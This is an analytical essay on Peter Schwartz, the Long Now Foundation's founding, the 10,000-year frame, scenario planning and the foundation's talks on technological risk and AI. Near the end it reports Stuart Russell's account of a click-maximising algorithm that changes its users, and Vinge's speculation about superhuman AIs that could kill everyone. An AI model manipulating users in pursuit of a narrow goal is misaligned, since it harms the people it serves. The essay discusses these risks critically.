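# Peter Schwartz, the Long Now Foundation and long-term thinking about technological risk

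## How the Long Now Foundation began and what Schwartz contributed, 1988–1999

The Long Now Foundation is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking and responsibility. A group of technologists, writers and business strategists founded it in 1996. Its best-known project is a mechanical clock inside a mountain in west Texas, designed to run for 10,000 years. Peter Schwartz, an American futurist who advised companies on planning under uncertainty, sat on the first board and proposed the 10,000-year span. The musician Brian Eno, another board member, supplied the phrase "long now", meaning a present that extends well beyond one lifetime and for which one feels responsible. The foundation defines it as the last 10,000 years and the next 10,000.

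### Schwartz and scenario planning

Schwartz earned a degree in aeronautical engineering and astronautics, then directed a centre at the research institute SRI International that studied business conditions and consumer values. According to *Peter Schwartz*, his early board page at the Long Now Foundation, he headed scenario planning for the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell in London from 1982 to 1986. In 1988 he co-founded Global Business Network (GBN), a scenario-planning firm, and became its chairman. His book on the method, *The Art of the Long View*, came out in 1991. He was also a script consultant on *WarGames*, a film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

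Scenario planning means working out several plausible futures and testing decisions against all of them, instead of forecasting one. Suppose an energy company wants to build a large gas terminal that needs twenty years of high prices to pay for itself. A forecaster would predict one price for each year, and the company would base its decision on those prices. Scenario planners would describe several ways the next twenty years could go. Demand might rise and keep prices high, or a neighbouring country might open a pipeline and halve them. The large terminal would make a big profit in the first scenario and bankrupt the company in the second. A smaller terminal with spare land for expansion would do tolerably well in both, and the managers can see this without knowing which scenario is more likely.

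The method is limited by how well the planners can imagine the main possibilities. Imagining them is hard over twenty years and much harder over centuries, a difficulty Schwartz discussed in a 2003 lecture, *The Art of the Really Long View*.

Schwartz's partners at GBN included Stewart Brand, who had edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture handbook of tools and ideas. Brand's CV, the Long Now Foundation's *Bio*, lists Jay Ogilvy, Napier Collyns and Lawrence Wilkinson as the other co-founders and records that Brand consulted for Shell's planning group from 1986 to 1989. So by the time anyone proposed a foundation, Brand and Schwartz had been in business together for years, advising large companies on planning beyond their budget periods.

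### From a clock to a foundation

The Long Now Foundation began with Danny Hillis's idea for a clock. Hillis designed supercomputers that split a problem among many processors working at once. *The Long Now Foundation* (2024), the Nevada Museum of Art's guide to the archive it holds, dates the idea to 1989; Hillis, in a conversation with Axel, placed it in the late 1980s or early 1990s. A written proposal followed in 1993. Hillis wanted a very large mechanical clock, driven by seasonal changes in temperature, that would tick once a year and bong once a century, with a cuckoo that would come out every millennium.

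In 1994 Hillis began to discuss the proposal with friends by email. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Timeline*, Brand replied that a clock might catch people's attention but something else would have to hold it. He suggested an institution like a library, which would store useful information for as long as the clock ran. At first, most of the friends took the plan for a joke or a midlife crisis, Hillis (1995) wrote in *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for *Wired*.

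The group kept talking online every week. In 1996 Brand incorporated a nonprofit under the name Clock/Library, and the correspondents became its board and held their first meeting in Sausalito, California. They renamed it the Long Now Foundation in 1997, at a design meeting in Aspen, and hired their first employee, Alexander Rose. The foundation received tax-exempt status in 1998.

Sources differ on the founding date. Brand (1998), in *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview for the website Edge, said June 1996, but the date usually given is 4 January 1996. Both may be right. The foundation lists its incorporation and first board meeting separately under 1996, without months, so January may be the date of the legal filing and June the date of the meeting, though this is a guess. Brand's CV gives an earlier date, 1995, when there was a weekly conversation but no organisation.

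*The Clock and Library Projects*, a founding statement the Long Now Foundation issued in autumn 1998, lists nine board members. Hillis and Brand were co-chairs. The others were Schwartz, Eno, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the software publisher Douglas Carlston, the forecaster Paul Saffo, Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, and Esther Dyson, who ran a computer-industry newsletter. Most of them made their living from fast-moving technology. When a reporter raised the irony in *Millennium Clock takes the long view* (Wylie, 1999), Brand replied, "I don't think it's penance as much as balance."

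Two employers covered part of the early cost. Disney, where Hillis then worked, paid for his time on the clock, and GBN paid for Brand's. Disney saw the clock as a possible attraction for its parks. Brand explained that GBN's motive was to get the firm "out of the notion that 20 years is the deep future". Most of its members looked no further ahead than that. Brand said that 20 years is the whole future for a business, but "for civilization 20 years is tomorrow afternoon." Schwartz chaired GBN at the time and presumably approved the funding, although Brand did not say who made the decision.

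### The ten thousand years

The foundation credits Schwartz by name with one idea, the 10,000-year span. Brand explained the reasoning in 1998. About 10,000 years ago the ice retreated, and people in the Middle East began to farm and domesticate animals. Farming made towns possible, and towns soon grew into cities, where civilisation happens. Ten thousand years is therefore roughly the length of civilisation so far, or in Brand's phrase "sort of the human now". The group then added the next 10,000 years, a horizon five hundred times as long as that of GBN's clients, because it wanted to reckon in "arithmetic time instead of exponential time". On an arithmetic scale every century takes up the same space, however much happens in it, and the present falls in the middle.

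Later accounts have a slightly different emphasis. The Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock* describes the 10,000 years as the period in which humans have had a stable climate and technological progress. All of these accounts come from Brand or the foundation, so they record how colleagues understood Schwartz.

Brand favored a span of ten thousand years because he thought frames of mind change by jumps. In 1978 the sociologist Elise Boulding had proposed a two-hundred-year "present", a century back and a century forward, reaching from one's grandparents to one's grandchildren. That seems the more natural choice, since people feel responsible for their grandchildren. In *The Long Now*, an extract from a 1999 book that the foundation now treats as a kind of manifesto, Brand conceded the comfort of two centuries but found them "too readily imaginable, too incremental". Ten thousand years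 is only four hundred generations, at twenty-five years each. Brand wanted readers to treat the last ten thousand years as last week and the next ten thousand as next week, and to see themselves in the middle of a story rather than at its end.

This argument is about how the number affects people, and it should be judged on that basis. The age of farming is no reason to think that anyone can plan for the year 12000, or that duties to later people end at exactly that point. Schwartz's proposal set a time frame but offered no method for making decisions within it, which scenario planning does over shorter spans.

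It is unclear whether the 10,000-year figure came from Schwartz, as the foundation says. Hillis's 1993 proposal does not include it. In his *Wired* essay, Hillis hoped the clock would last ten thousand years, "about as long as the history of human technology", and did not mention Schwartz. In Scientific American, he again presented the interval as a personal choice, made because the record of civilisation goes back about that far. The foundation's timeline lists both the essay and Schwartz's suggestion under 1995. The essay mentions the death of Jonas Salk, who died that June, so Hillis finished it in the second half of the year, when the friends had been exchanging emails for months. Schwartz may have given Hillis the figure, or the two may have reached it separately.

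Hillis and Schwartz also used the number to measure different things. Hillis used it for how long a machine should last. Schwartz, in the wording of the 1998 statement, suggested it as a "time envelope" for the whole project, covering as much of the past as of the future. The foundation adopted the second use, and on the evidence, it is fair to credit Schwartz with it.

### Founder or founding board member

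The Long Now Foundation's present website names three founders, Brand, Hillis and Eno, as does the Nevada Museum of Art. But the foundation has not always named only those three. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists eight founding board members under the question "Who founded Long Now?", including Schwartz but not Kapor. Anyone who relied on that answer could reasonably call Schwartz a founder.

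Eno's title also varies between sources. The Interval's *A Place for Conversation*, on the website of the foundation's bar and event space, describes him as a "founding board member", the same standing as Schwartz. Brand's CV, updated in 2013, lists only Brand and Hillis as co-founders, with Schwartz and Eno as board members. Schwartz's own early page describes him only as a board member, and the current one, the Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz*, as an emeritus member.

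Schwartz is best described as a founding board member. Hillis had the idea and Brand built the organisation, and no account gives Schwartz a comparable part in either. The museum's archive holds years of email among Brand, Hillis and Eno about the foundation's creation and philosophy, which suggests that those three did the most to shape it. The museum is still processing the archive, so the details could change.

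### Why build a clock?

The founders started from a complaint about the year 2000. When Hillis was a child, people talked about what would happen by 2000, and thirty years later they were still talking about what would happen by then. Hillis wrote that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life. In the mid-1990s, 2005 seemed too far off to plan for. The round number was only part of the problem, because it gave people a convenient place to stop thinking ahead. After 2000 had passed, the foundation reworded Hillis's complaint in *The Foundation*, a page updated in 2002, to say that people no longer mention any future date at all.

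Hillis linked the wall to rising curves for population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and computer memory per dollar. All four seemed to shoot upward just after the turn of the century, towards "The Singularity". The term usually means a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes ours and we can no longer foresee the future. Hillis used it more broadly to mean the end of everything familiar, and none of his four curves measured machine intelligence.

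Brand linked this unease to responsibility. He argued that technology was changing so fast that nobody could say what the Web would look like in ten months, let alone in a hundred years. A future that people cannot foresee feels out of reach, so they stop feeling responsible for it. "You're not really responsible because it's such a black hole," he said. He thought one could say more about agriculture a century ahead than about any high technology.

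Brand's argument is weakest where it moves from foresight to responsibility, because someone who stores unlabelled chemicals near a school is responsible even if they can't foresee who will be hurt. But Brand was describing how people feel, and his claim is plausible as psychology. Hillis had already described caring without foresight in the *Wired* essay, where he wrote, "I cannot imagine the future, but I care about it."

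If the trouble is a feeling, better forecasts will not cure it, so the group built a clock. Hillis wanted it to keep pace with the seasons rather than with exponential change. Because gears wear down over centuries and their ratios drift, he used a binary mechanical calculator instead. Its wheels flip small switches as they turn, and a cog moves the clock's face only when a calculation is complete. Noon sunlight corrects any error that builds up. People could repair the clock with Bronze Age tools. Daily temperature changes could have wound it indefinitely, but Brand wanted visitors to wind it because he thought a clock that ran untended would lose its point. The first prototype, eight feet tall, struck twice as 1999 ended.

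The foundation also writes years with five digits, 01998 for 1998, as a smaller, daily reminder of the span Schwartz had proposed. The habit began as a joke about the Year 2000 bug, the fault in computers that stored years as two digits. Four-digit years will fail in the same way in about 8,000 years.

Brand's book added the more general idea, now known as pace layers, that a civilisation has fast and slow parts and needs both. Fashion and commerce move quickly, governance more slowly, and nature more slowly still. Harm comes when people do slow work at a fast layer's speed. In Brand's best example, a nine-year study in Africa concluded that burning new woody growth could not keep trees from taking over open grassland. A forty-year study proved that it could, though it takes more than a decade of fires to stop the roots from resprouting. Detecting danger can also require slow work. Measurements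 of carbon dioxide in Hawaii, begun in 1958, showed a rise from 315 to 362 parts per million only because scientists kept them going through forty years of budget worries and changing scientific fashion.

That is the closest the founders came in these years to a theory of technological risk. They did not write about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. The 1998 statement includes a proposal for a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with long-term consequences, which the library might keep, but no list of dangers. The founders treated catastrophe mainly as something the clock and the library should survive. O'Brien (1999), in *Now and Forever*, described a library meant to endure nuclear holocaust, earthquakes and the next ice age. Brand suggested that if people were to leave Earth or die off, and there was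 enough warning, somebody should set the clock to wind itself.

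## Schwartz's attempts to think in centuries, 2003–2013

On 12 December 2003 Schwartz gave a lecture in San Francisco called *The Art of the Really Long View*, in which he tried to supply part of the method that his 10,000-year span lacked. He told the audience that he had never given the talk before. The Long Now Foundation had advertised it as a talk on "ways to engage the next several hundred years", and it followed one by Eno in the foundation's new monthly series.

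### Ideas in place of scenarios

Scenario planning had developed in organisations that looked five, ten or at most 25 years ahead. Schwartz estimated that only 25 to 30% of large companies did any serious long-term thinking. Over 20 years, a planner can assume that an oil company and the countries it drills in will probably still exist, and that its managers will live about as long as their parents did. Over three centuries, none of these assumptions is safe, and there are far too many uncertainties to sort into three or four scenarios.

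Schwartz said he was not doing scenario planning that night, although he kept its main questions: which forces matter, which of them are uncertain, how they might play out and what to do about it. He also needed a theory of why history goes the way it does. He compared the job to that of Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who works out the future of an empire.

Schwartz's theory was that people constantly struggle to avoid killing each other too much, to live within what ecosystems can support, to find meaning and to do great things, and that ideas are their best weapon in this struggle. Brand's notes for the Long Now Foundation, which cover a small preview discussion the night before, record his claim that ideas are the most durable and influential human artefacts. New ideas come from older ideas, practical problems, new instruments and sometimes one person's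 insight. Molecular biology, for example, could not emerge until both biology and chemistry existed.

Although nobody can predict a discovery, a forecaster can list the big problems that people have no good ideas for yet, and ask how a good idea for each would change the world. In the lecture, that list replaced scenarios.

Schwartz distinguished powerful ideas, which spread and last for centuries, from good ideas, which improve life for the people who hold them. He considered science, art and law both powerful and good. Colonialism was powerful until people stopped believing in it, and after that its end was certain, though not when or how it would happen. At the preview he proposed monotheism as an extremely powerful idea whose goodness was increasingly questionable.

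It is hard to tell good powerful ideas from bad ones in advance. The preview group imagined comparing communism with capitalism in about 1890, and Brand thought most of them would have picked communism. Hillis suggested that bad powerful ideas mask reality, while good ones have reality checks built in, as markets do. This is a usable test, because one can ask whether a new idea's believers would ever find out it was wrong. Markets are a mixed example, though, since for most of their history prices did not reflect carbon dioxide emissions.

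### "Better" as more options

Schwartz thought a better future meant a better material and inner life for each person but, over the long run, mainly more options. This is the foundation's standard of keeping options open, which means leaving later generations at least as many choices as we had. He feared that his own generation was failing to meet it. He said his parents had handed him a great future, but he was not convinced he was handing one to his son. A listener who wrote up the event in *A talk by Peter Schwartz* (2003) found this too gloomy and pointed to the internet and cheap flights.

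At the preview, someone raised "toxic choice", the stupor that comes over shoppers in a huge supermarket. A more serious difficulty is that options come with burdens, and Schwartz's own views on nuclear waste are an example. The US government planned to bury the waste inside Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Schwartz (2002) favoured storing it there while investing in recycling, to "create future options for our children", who would probably want to dig the fuel up. Six years later, in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, Schwartz (2008) called storage for 10,000 years or more "a silly idea" and preferred to keep the waste in temporary storage for a few decades and then recycle it.

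Although Schwartz proposed the 10,000-year span, this view follows from his standard, because a sealed vault takes a choice away. Temporary storage also leaves someone to guard the casks, and counting options does not settle how much work one generation may fairly leave to the next.

### Population and the five big questions

To organise the problems, Schwartz borrowed an equation that he credited to the biologist Paul Ehrlich:

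I = P × A × T

In the equation I = P × A × T, I is humanity's impact on the environment, P is population, A is affluence (how much each person consumes) and T is technology (how much damage each unit of consumption does). If the population doubles and everyone consumes three times as much, the damage per unit has to fall to a sixth of what it was to keep the total impact the same. Schwartz used the equation to sort possible worlds, not to calculate anything. In one such world, a large population lives well on clean technology, and in another, a large population lives miserably.

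He described four population futures. In the first, 50 to 100 billion people fill every piece of land about as densely as Switzerland. (Switzerland's density would give about 30 billion, so his world would be more crowded than that.) The second has a few billion people, roughly as now. The third has about a million, who might be the survivors of a disaster or might have chosen to be few and live on what he called "100,000 acre haciendas". In the fourth, people have wiped themselves out at some point in the next 10,000 years. He thought the population would probably peak and then decline over two or three centuries, so people in 2200 might worry about having too few children.

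Several of his open problems were social. He asked whether people do terrible things because they are evil or because they are ill, whether faith or reason will prevail, and how billions of people can feel like citizens of anything. He also wanted an equivalent of the rule of law for ecosystems, to replace what he saw as arbitrary power over them. Five questions about science and technology headed his list:

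1. Will people gain real control of matter, energy and biology? He guessed yes, within a few centuries.
2. How does the climate change, over both short and long periods? He called this probably the biggest near-term crisis for civilisation.
3. Can people live far beyond the present limit of about 120 years?
4. What cheap, clean energy will replace oil, gas and coal?
5. Will people stay on Earth or leave it, and can they protect themselves against asteroids?

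The formula I = PAT suits damage that builds up with consumption, such as pollution, but is much less useful for sudden dangers. If a small group released an engineered virus, the harm would barely depend on the size of the population or how much people bought. Schwartz covered sudden dangers only through the fourth population future and an aside about asteroids, which he called a possible wildcard.

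### The odds of lasting 10,000 years

Schwartz gave no probability for the future in which humanity is extinct. The following illustration is not his. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 0.01% every year. The chance of surviving n years is then 0.9999^n. Over 20 years, the chance of survival is 99.8%, so a company can reasonably ignore the danger. Over 10,000 years, it is about 37%. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, people would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.001%.

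The weak point is the assumption that the risk stays constant. If it were instead 2% a year for fifty years and zero ever after, the chance of surviving all 10,000 years would be almost the same, at 36%, but people would need to focus on getting through the next fifty years rather than on building institutions that stay careful for millennia. Real dangers can be concentrated in a short period like this. The novelist Vernor Vinge, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, wrote of "the narrow passage of 1970-1990", when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days.

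The calculation also treats the rate as known. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or zero, the average is still 0.01%, but the chance of survival rises to 57%. The calculation leaves out learning, which could lower the risk, and disasters that ruin civilisation without killing everyone.

### AI, gray goo and genetic engineering

In the lecture, Schwartz presented AI as a solution to one of his worries, that people were learning more than anyone could keep up with. He had studied engineering without taking any biology, but a National Academy of Engineering project he was now part of had concluded that an engineer in 2020 would need life sciences as well as computing. He expected the list of necessary subjects to keep growing, but this did not trouble him much because he thought AIs would take care of much of the problem.

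Schwartz left AI off his list of dangers, but not because he expected little of computers. He told the audience that the computer revolution had hardly begun and that their PCs were the horse and cart of the computer age. The idea that machines might transform everything was also familiar. One audience member, who wrote *A talk by Peter Schwartz*, had arrived doubting that anyone could plan for centuries if computers were soon going to improve themselves.

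When a listener asked how to model the effects of technologies that nobody understands, such as genetic engineering gone wrong, Schwartz called it one of the hardest intellectual problems there is. He said forecasters often get such things wrong because the technology changes the setting in which they are trying to describe it. As an example, he had suggested to Brand that people might tamper with natural DNA until it decayed, in a biological version of "gray goo", the scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything. Brand had replied that living systems correct themselves and would eventually recover even from a massive die-off. Schwartz thought Brand was probably right.

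Brand's reply is reassuring about life on Earth but not about people, because a civilisation could end permanently even if the biosphere recovered. After the worst die-offs, recovery takes millions of years, and the species that died out do not come back.

Schwartz's own remedy was more imagination, though he admitted that people easily hold it back. He and Brand had advised on *Minority Report*, a film set around 2050, and the advisers left out nearly all the biology they expected by then because they thought audiences would find it too weird.

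### Cooling, nuclear power and the sun

Schwartz took sudden cooling more seriously than any other climate danger. The Pentagon had hired him to study it, and in October 2003 *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario* (Schwartz and Randall 2003) described how warming could cause it. Melting ice and extra rain make the North Atlantic less salty and therefore less dense. The water stops sinking as it used to, and the current that carries heat north slows or stops. In the scenario, this happens after 2010, and temperatures in northern Europe fall by up to 6°F within a decade. Schwartz and Randall cautioned that the scenario was "not the most likely" and that the risk was "quite possibly small".

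Schwartz was less careful in person. In the lecture two months later, he said he was not sure but thought abrupt cooling more likely than continued warming, and he estimated that the cooling would halve the number of people the Earth could support. He had written the scenario to make generals think, but by January 2006 he saw it as something close to a forecast and considered it very likely that continued warming would set off radical climate instability.

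The 2006 remark comes from a debate with Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which Brand summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Nuclear Power, Climate Change and the Next 10,000 Years* (2006). The threat of abrupt climate change had persuaded Schwartz to support nuclear power. He argued that a sudden shift to a colder, drier world could cut the population from 6.5 billion to as few as 2 billion, mostly through war. He thought renewables could not meet all energy needs, which left coal or nuclear for electricity. Cavanagh accepted the danger and did not rule nuclear out, but objected that it had never competed in an open market. He wanted governments to limit carbon emissions and let every clean technology compete. Cavanagh's approach arguably applied Schwartz's own principles better, since it kept options open and did not require anyone to guess which technology would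 win.

The cooling did not happen between 2010 and 2020. A workshop of 61 experts has since reviewed the question, and MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report broad agreement that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms. But about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate a man-made trend from natural swings, and the evidence that the circulation ever collapsed completely is weaker than scientists used to think. Schwartz was right to raise the danger, but on present evidence he was wrong to treat it as the likely outcome.

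He did worse on solar power. In 2003 he said solar, wind and nuclear probably could not solve the problem and that nothing on the horizon could power the world once fossil fuels ran out. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the world generated 2,778 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2025, more than ten times as much as in 2015, and solar met three-quarters of the growth in demand. Renewables as a whole overtook coal, with 33.8% of generation against 33.0%. Argus Media reported that world demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours, so solar supplied just under 9% of it.

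Electricity is only part of energy use. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* points out that across all energy, clean sources have made real headway only in the past decade. Schwartz's claim about what will replace fossil fuels over centuries therefore remains open. But his reason for it, the low energy density of sunlight, was poor, because the Earth receives thousands of times more solar energy than people use. The real obstacles were cost and storage, and in the 2006 debate he named cheaper solar and better storage as technologies he would like to see. Battery costs fell by 45% in 2025 alone.

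### Population since 2003

His forecast of a peak followed by a decline has held up best. The United Nations (2024) expects about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and slightly fewer by 2100. Two economists put the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026). IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives projections to 2300 by the researcher Samir KC. The central one falls to about 4.2 billion, and the others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

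Schwartz's high population figures look much too large. After his 2003 figure of 50 to 100 billion, he suggested 36 billion for the year 2300 in a 2013 Long Now Foundation talk, *The Starships ARE Coming*, assuming that religious faith would keep families large. But one of the two economists says that fertility is falling in both conservative and liberal societies and across religious backgrounds. Believers may go on having more children than their neighbours and still have too few to make the population grow.

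### Did anyone choose better?

When someone asked Schwartz in 2003 how to hold futurists accountable, he answered that anyone who describes several futures can easily get the future right. He said futurists should be judged by whether anybody did something better as a result of their work. He repeated this at a later foundation event. In *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, he said that a planner whose scenarios are brilliant but ignored by everyone has failed.

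By that standard, the record is thin. The Pentagon report urged the government to treat abrupt climate change as a national security concern, and WBUR interviewed Schwartz about it on the radio in *Abrupt Climate Change* (2004). But when he looked back on the work in 2008, he named no policy that had changed. The only person it clearly influenced was Schwartz himself, who came to support nuclear power. That was a reasonable choice for someone worried about coal, but his claim that nuclear was the only meaningful alternative to it has aged badly.

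In the lecture he cited nanotechnology as a success. He and Brand had helped map out its possible paths more than a decade earlier, when most scientists considered it bad science fiction. Shortly before the lecture, President Bush had signed an act to create a national office for it. Their work may well have helped bring this about, but the order of events doesn't show how much.

### The argument over optimism

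In 2003 Schwartz used a book by the historian Niall Ferguson to argue that human choices matter. Ferguson asked what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the First World War, and concluded that Europe might have avoided Hitler. On 28 April 2008 they debated human progress at a foundation event. According to Brand's summary for the Long Now Foundation (2008), Schwartz said he had planned a book called *The Case for Optimism* until Ferguson's history of twentieth-century violence derailed it.

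Ferguson accused Schwartz of "heuristic bias", meaning that he mistook his own experience for a general rule. *The Art of the Long View* has a chapter on "The Global Teenager", which Ferguson attributed to Schwartz having been a teenager "when teenagers mattered". Ferguson also traced Schwartz's "faith in technology" to his training as an engineer, and compared him to people before 1914 who thought that trade and invention had made war impossible. Schwartz agreed that the parallel was worrying.

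As his main evidence, Schwartz said that 5% of humans died by violence in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.2% in the second half. That is a huge fall, but fifty years is a short time for judging rare events. If the chance of another world war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 60% chance of avoiding one for half a century. The fall could therefore reflect either a safer world or fairly good luck.

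Schwartz also had a personal reason for optimism. His parents had survived slave-labour camps and he was born in a camp for displaced people, so, he said, "It would be churlish not to be an optimist." Ferguson answered that the same history should make him sceptical about technology, because Nazi Germany led the world in science in 1940.

Schwartz's best argument for optimism was practical. He said it "lets you imagine how you can overcome problems", which gives people a reason to act. That is a good case for looking for solutions, but it does not make them more likely to exist. Ferguson wanted people to concentrate on worst cases. A planner needs both habits, as Schwartz's own firm, GBN, once found out. Two weeks before the Mexican peso collapsed, it had three scenarios for Mexico, which Schwartz later summed up as good, better and best. He blamed a lack of diversity in the room. Inviting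 a critic like Ferguson was one remedy, and years later the two appeared together again on a Salesforce podcast, *Scenario Planning to Prepare for the Future*.

Schwartz's starship talk of September 2013 has something of the Mexican problem. His interest in starships went back at least to the Long Now Foundation's *Long Conversation 12 of 19* (2010), in which he asked a NASA director about them. In the 2013 talk, he described four futures for the next 300 years. In one, people never get far. In the others, religious believers, refugees from a dying planet or trillionaires set out for other stars, in ships that might carry whole societies, sleeping passengers or human minds copied into machines. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he concluded that "Galactic civilization is almost inevitable."

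Planners choose scenarios to be different, not equally probable, so an outcome that occurs in three out of four is not necessarily likely, let alone inevitable. Schwartz had already drawn his conclusion at a symposium that May. File 770's *Starship Century Symposium* reports that he said his confidence rested on our society's inventive capacity. A listener replied that this was the view from a technological peak, and that anyone looking ahead from Easter Island during its ecological collapse would have thought collapse inevitable.

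## The foundation's talks and wagers on technological danger and AI, 2002–2026

Schwartz's 2003 lecture was the second event in a series that the foundation still runs, now called Long Now Talks. Most of what the foundation has presented to the public about AI came from guests in that series, who disagreed with one another.

### How the series works

About once a month, a guest gives a public lecture in San Francisco and then takes questions, usually relayed by a host. In 2019, according to an announcement on the Long Now Foundation's mailing list, members paying $8 a month could also watch online and send in questions. Anyone could download the audio and Brand's written summaries for free. Those summaries are the most convenient record of the early talks, but they are short and may reflect the opinions of Brand, who was a host.

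Brand chose the speakers too. A Long Now Foundation podcast listing describes the series as "curated and hosted" by him, though more recent notes say only that he started it. Schwartz helped pay for the series. The foundation's event page for Brockman (2019) lists him among the sponsors, who gave $5,000 or $15,000 a year and could have dinner with the speakers.

### Three talks on the singularity

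Brand had already written about the singularity in his 1999 book. In *The Singularity*, he traced the metaphor to the physics of black holes and presented it as the answer to what happens if technology just keeps accelerating. The idea is awkward for a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, because there is little point in planning for centuries if nobody can see past some date in the next few decades.

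In *The Singularity*, a talk with the same title as Brand's chapter, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling (2004) argued against the idea of a singularity. He thought that people who predicted one had never defined "intelligence", which let them claim it would grow as fast as they liked. He also argued that acceleration was uneven, since computer networks had raced ahead while water networks had not. The atomic bomb, he said, had suddenly changed the world but then "blended in with other tools and problems". He also thought the idea made people passive, because someone who trusts a smooth curve sees no need to persuade voters or raise money.

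Sterling's weakest argument was that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea, had written that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so its absence before 2005 did not count against his prediction.

Sterling did worry about "human cognition becoming industrialized", and he asked how people could slow a runaway technology. Scientists might award a sort of Nobel Prize for relinquishing research. Commerce might strip science of its prestige, though the work would still be dangerous. Or the technology might destroy a few cities, after which a world government would put suspect researchers under intense surveillance. The third is more a warning than a proposal, and a good one, because governments tend to write harsher rules after a disaster than the ones they could have agreed on before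 it.

A year later the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, told 650 people that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. According to Brand's summary, he concluded that the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000, and the next 100 years as much as the last 20,000. The arithmetic seems to go like this. Count the decade just ended as 10 years' worth of progress, and let each decade bring twice as much as the one before. The next n decades then bring

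20 × (2ⁿ − 1) years' worth.

That is 10,220 years' worth of progress over nine decades and 20,460 over ten, which matches his figures. But these are years at today's pace, not the last 10,000 years as people lived them. If the rate of progress has always doubled every decade, all of the past adds up to only 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years' worth, and the next decade alone would equal it. Brand had wanted the foundation to think in arithmetic time, but on Kurzweil's exponential view nearly all of this century's progress comes toward its end.

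Kurzweil supported the law with many graphs of exponential trends, including growth in chips, storage and internet traffic and the falling cost of reading genomes. The dot-com crash did not show up on his curve for online sales. His argument is weak where it moves from computing to other fields, because cheaper chips do not make the things that depend on them improve at the same speed. He expected computers to have disappeared into clothing and bodies by 2010, with images projected straight onto the retina, but by then people had smartphones instead.

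Brand's summary mentions no danger from AI. It says that Kurzweil expected a "soft takeoff", a gradual transition instead of a sudden jump, and that other believers in the singularity thought him rather conservative for it. The only question that stumped him came from Brand, who asked whether anything will or should remain slow. After a long pause, Kurzweil said that even meditation would get faster.

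Vinge gave a talk in February 2007 called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe, and that AIs would pass humans with shocking suddenness once they could teach themselves. But he doubted they would exterminate people. He expected them to be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since humans can function without a network. When Brand asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said about four hours.

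Brand was joking, but he had found the gap in Vinge's argument. Vinge gave no good reason to expect that wisdom would follow so closely on power, or that it would include any concern for people. Also, a few thousand humans kept somewhere safe would be enough for a backup, and that would be an existential catastrophe for humanity even though the species had not gone extinct.

Vinge spent the rest of the evening on scenario planning, Schwartz's profession, working through the futures he considered less likely. In all of them, software fails to keep up with hardware. Huge projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips that they cannot use, and progress in hardware stalls. After that, nations might blunder into nuclear war, or the population might settle peacefully at about 3 billion. Vinge thought it more plausible that civilisation would repeatedly fall and recover. In his notes for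 the talk, he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space, though not as an escape from the singularity. His reason was that humanity has only one experiment running and can't learn from a disaster that ends it.

So far the opposite of his premise has happened. Researchers found that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, improve with more computing power, and demand for chips rose sharply.

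### "Possible Minds", 2019

Twelve years later the foundation devoted a whole evening of the series to AI. In *Possible Minds* (2019), the literary agent John Brockman interviewed the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all contributed to his book of the same name. Kevin Kelly ran the discussion afterwards. The foundation later published a post about George Church's and George Dyson's essays in the book, but neither was on stage.

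In a clip the foundation published as *The purpose that we put into the machine*, Russell says that this purpose has to be "the purpose that we desire, otherwise we're toast." His example was the software that picks what people see on social media. According to an attendee's notes, steve.blog's *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019), Russell argued that the goal of such a program is to maximise clicks, which it can do by changing the user.

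If someone with mixed tastes clicks on one item in twenty, while a committed partisan clicks on one partisan item in five, a program rewarded for clicks will get more of them over time by turning the first person into the second, though its designers never asked for that. The program needs only a goal that leaves out something people care about and a way to influence them, not malice or great intelligence.

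According to the same notes, Russell also said that this algorithm had "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy" with 50 lines of code. That was a wild exaggeration, since the EU and NATO still exist. The note-taker also argued with him about the feedback loop. How far social media has changed people's politics is an empirical question. The argument about badly chosen goals holds either way, and it matters more as programs become more capable.

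Gopnik said that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, is good at finding statistical patterns in huge collections of data but limited at thinking up new ideas, and that three- and four-year-olds infer causes better than the best scientists. This was a reasonable description of AI systems in 2019, but it does not fit those of 2026. The Long Now Foundation's *Alison Gopnik on the Long Term Future of AI* gives her longer-range view that AI will change humanity profoundly without people noticing. If Russell is right, this is less comforting than it sounds, because people can't object to a machine changing them if they don't notice it.

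Brooks warned against judging a machine's abilities as we would a person's. Someone who does one task well can usually do related ones, but an AI may not be able to. He also pointed out that machines use far more energy to learn than children do, although once a machine has learned something, anyone can copy it for free.

### Asteroids, engineered life and nuclear weapons

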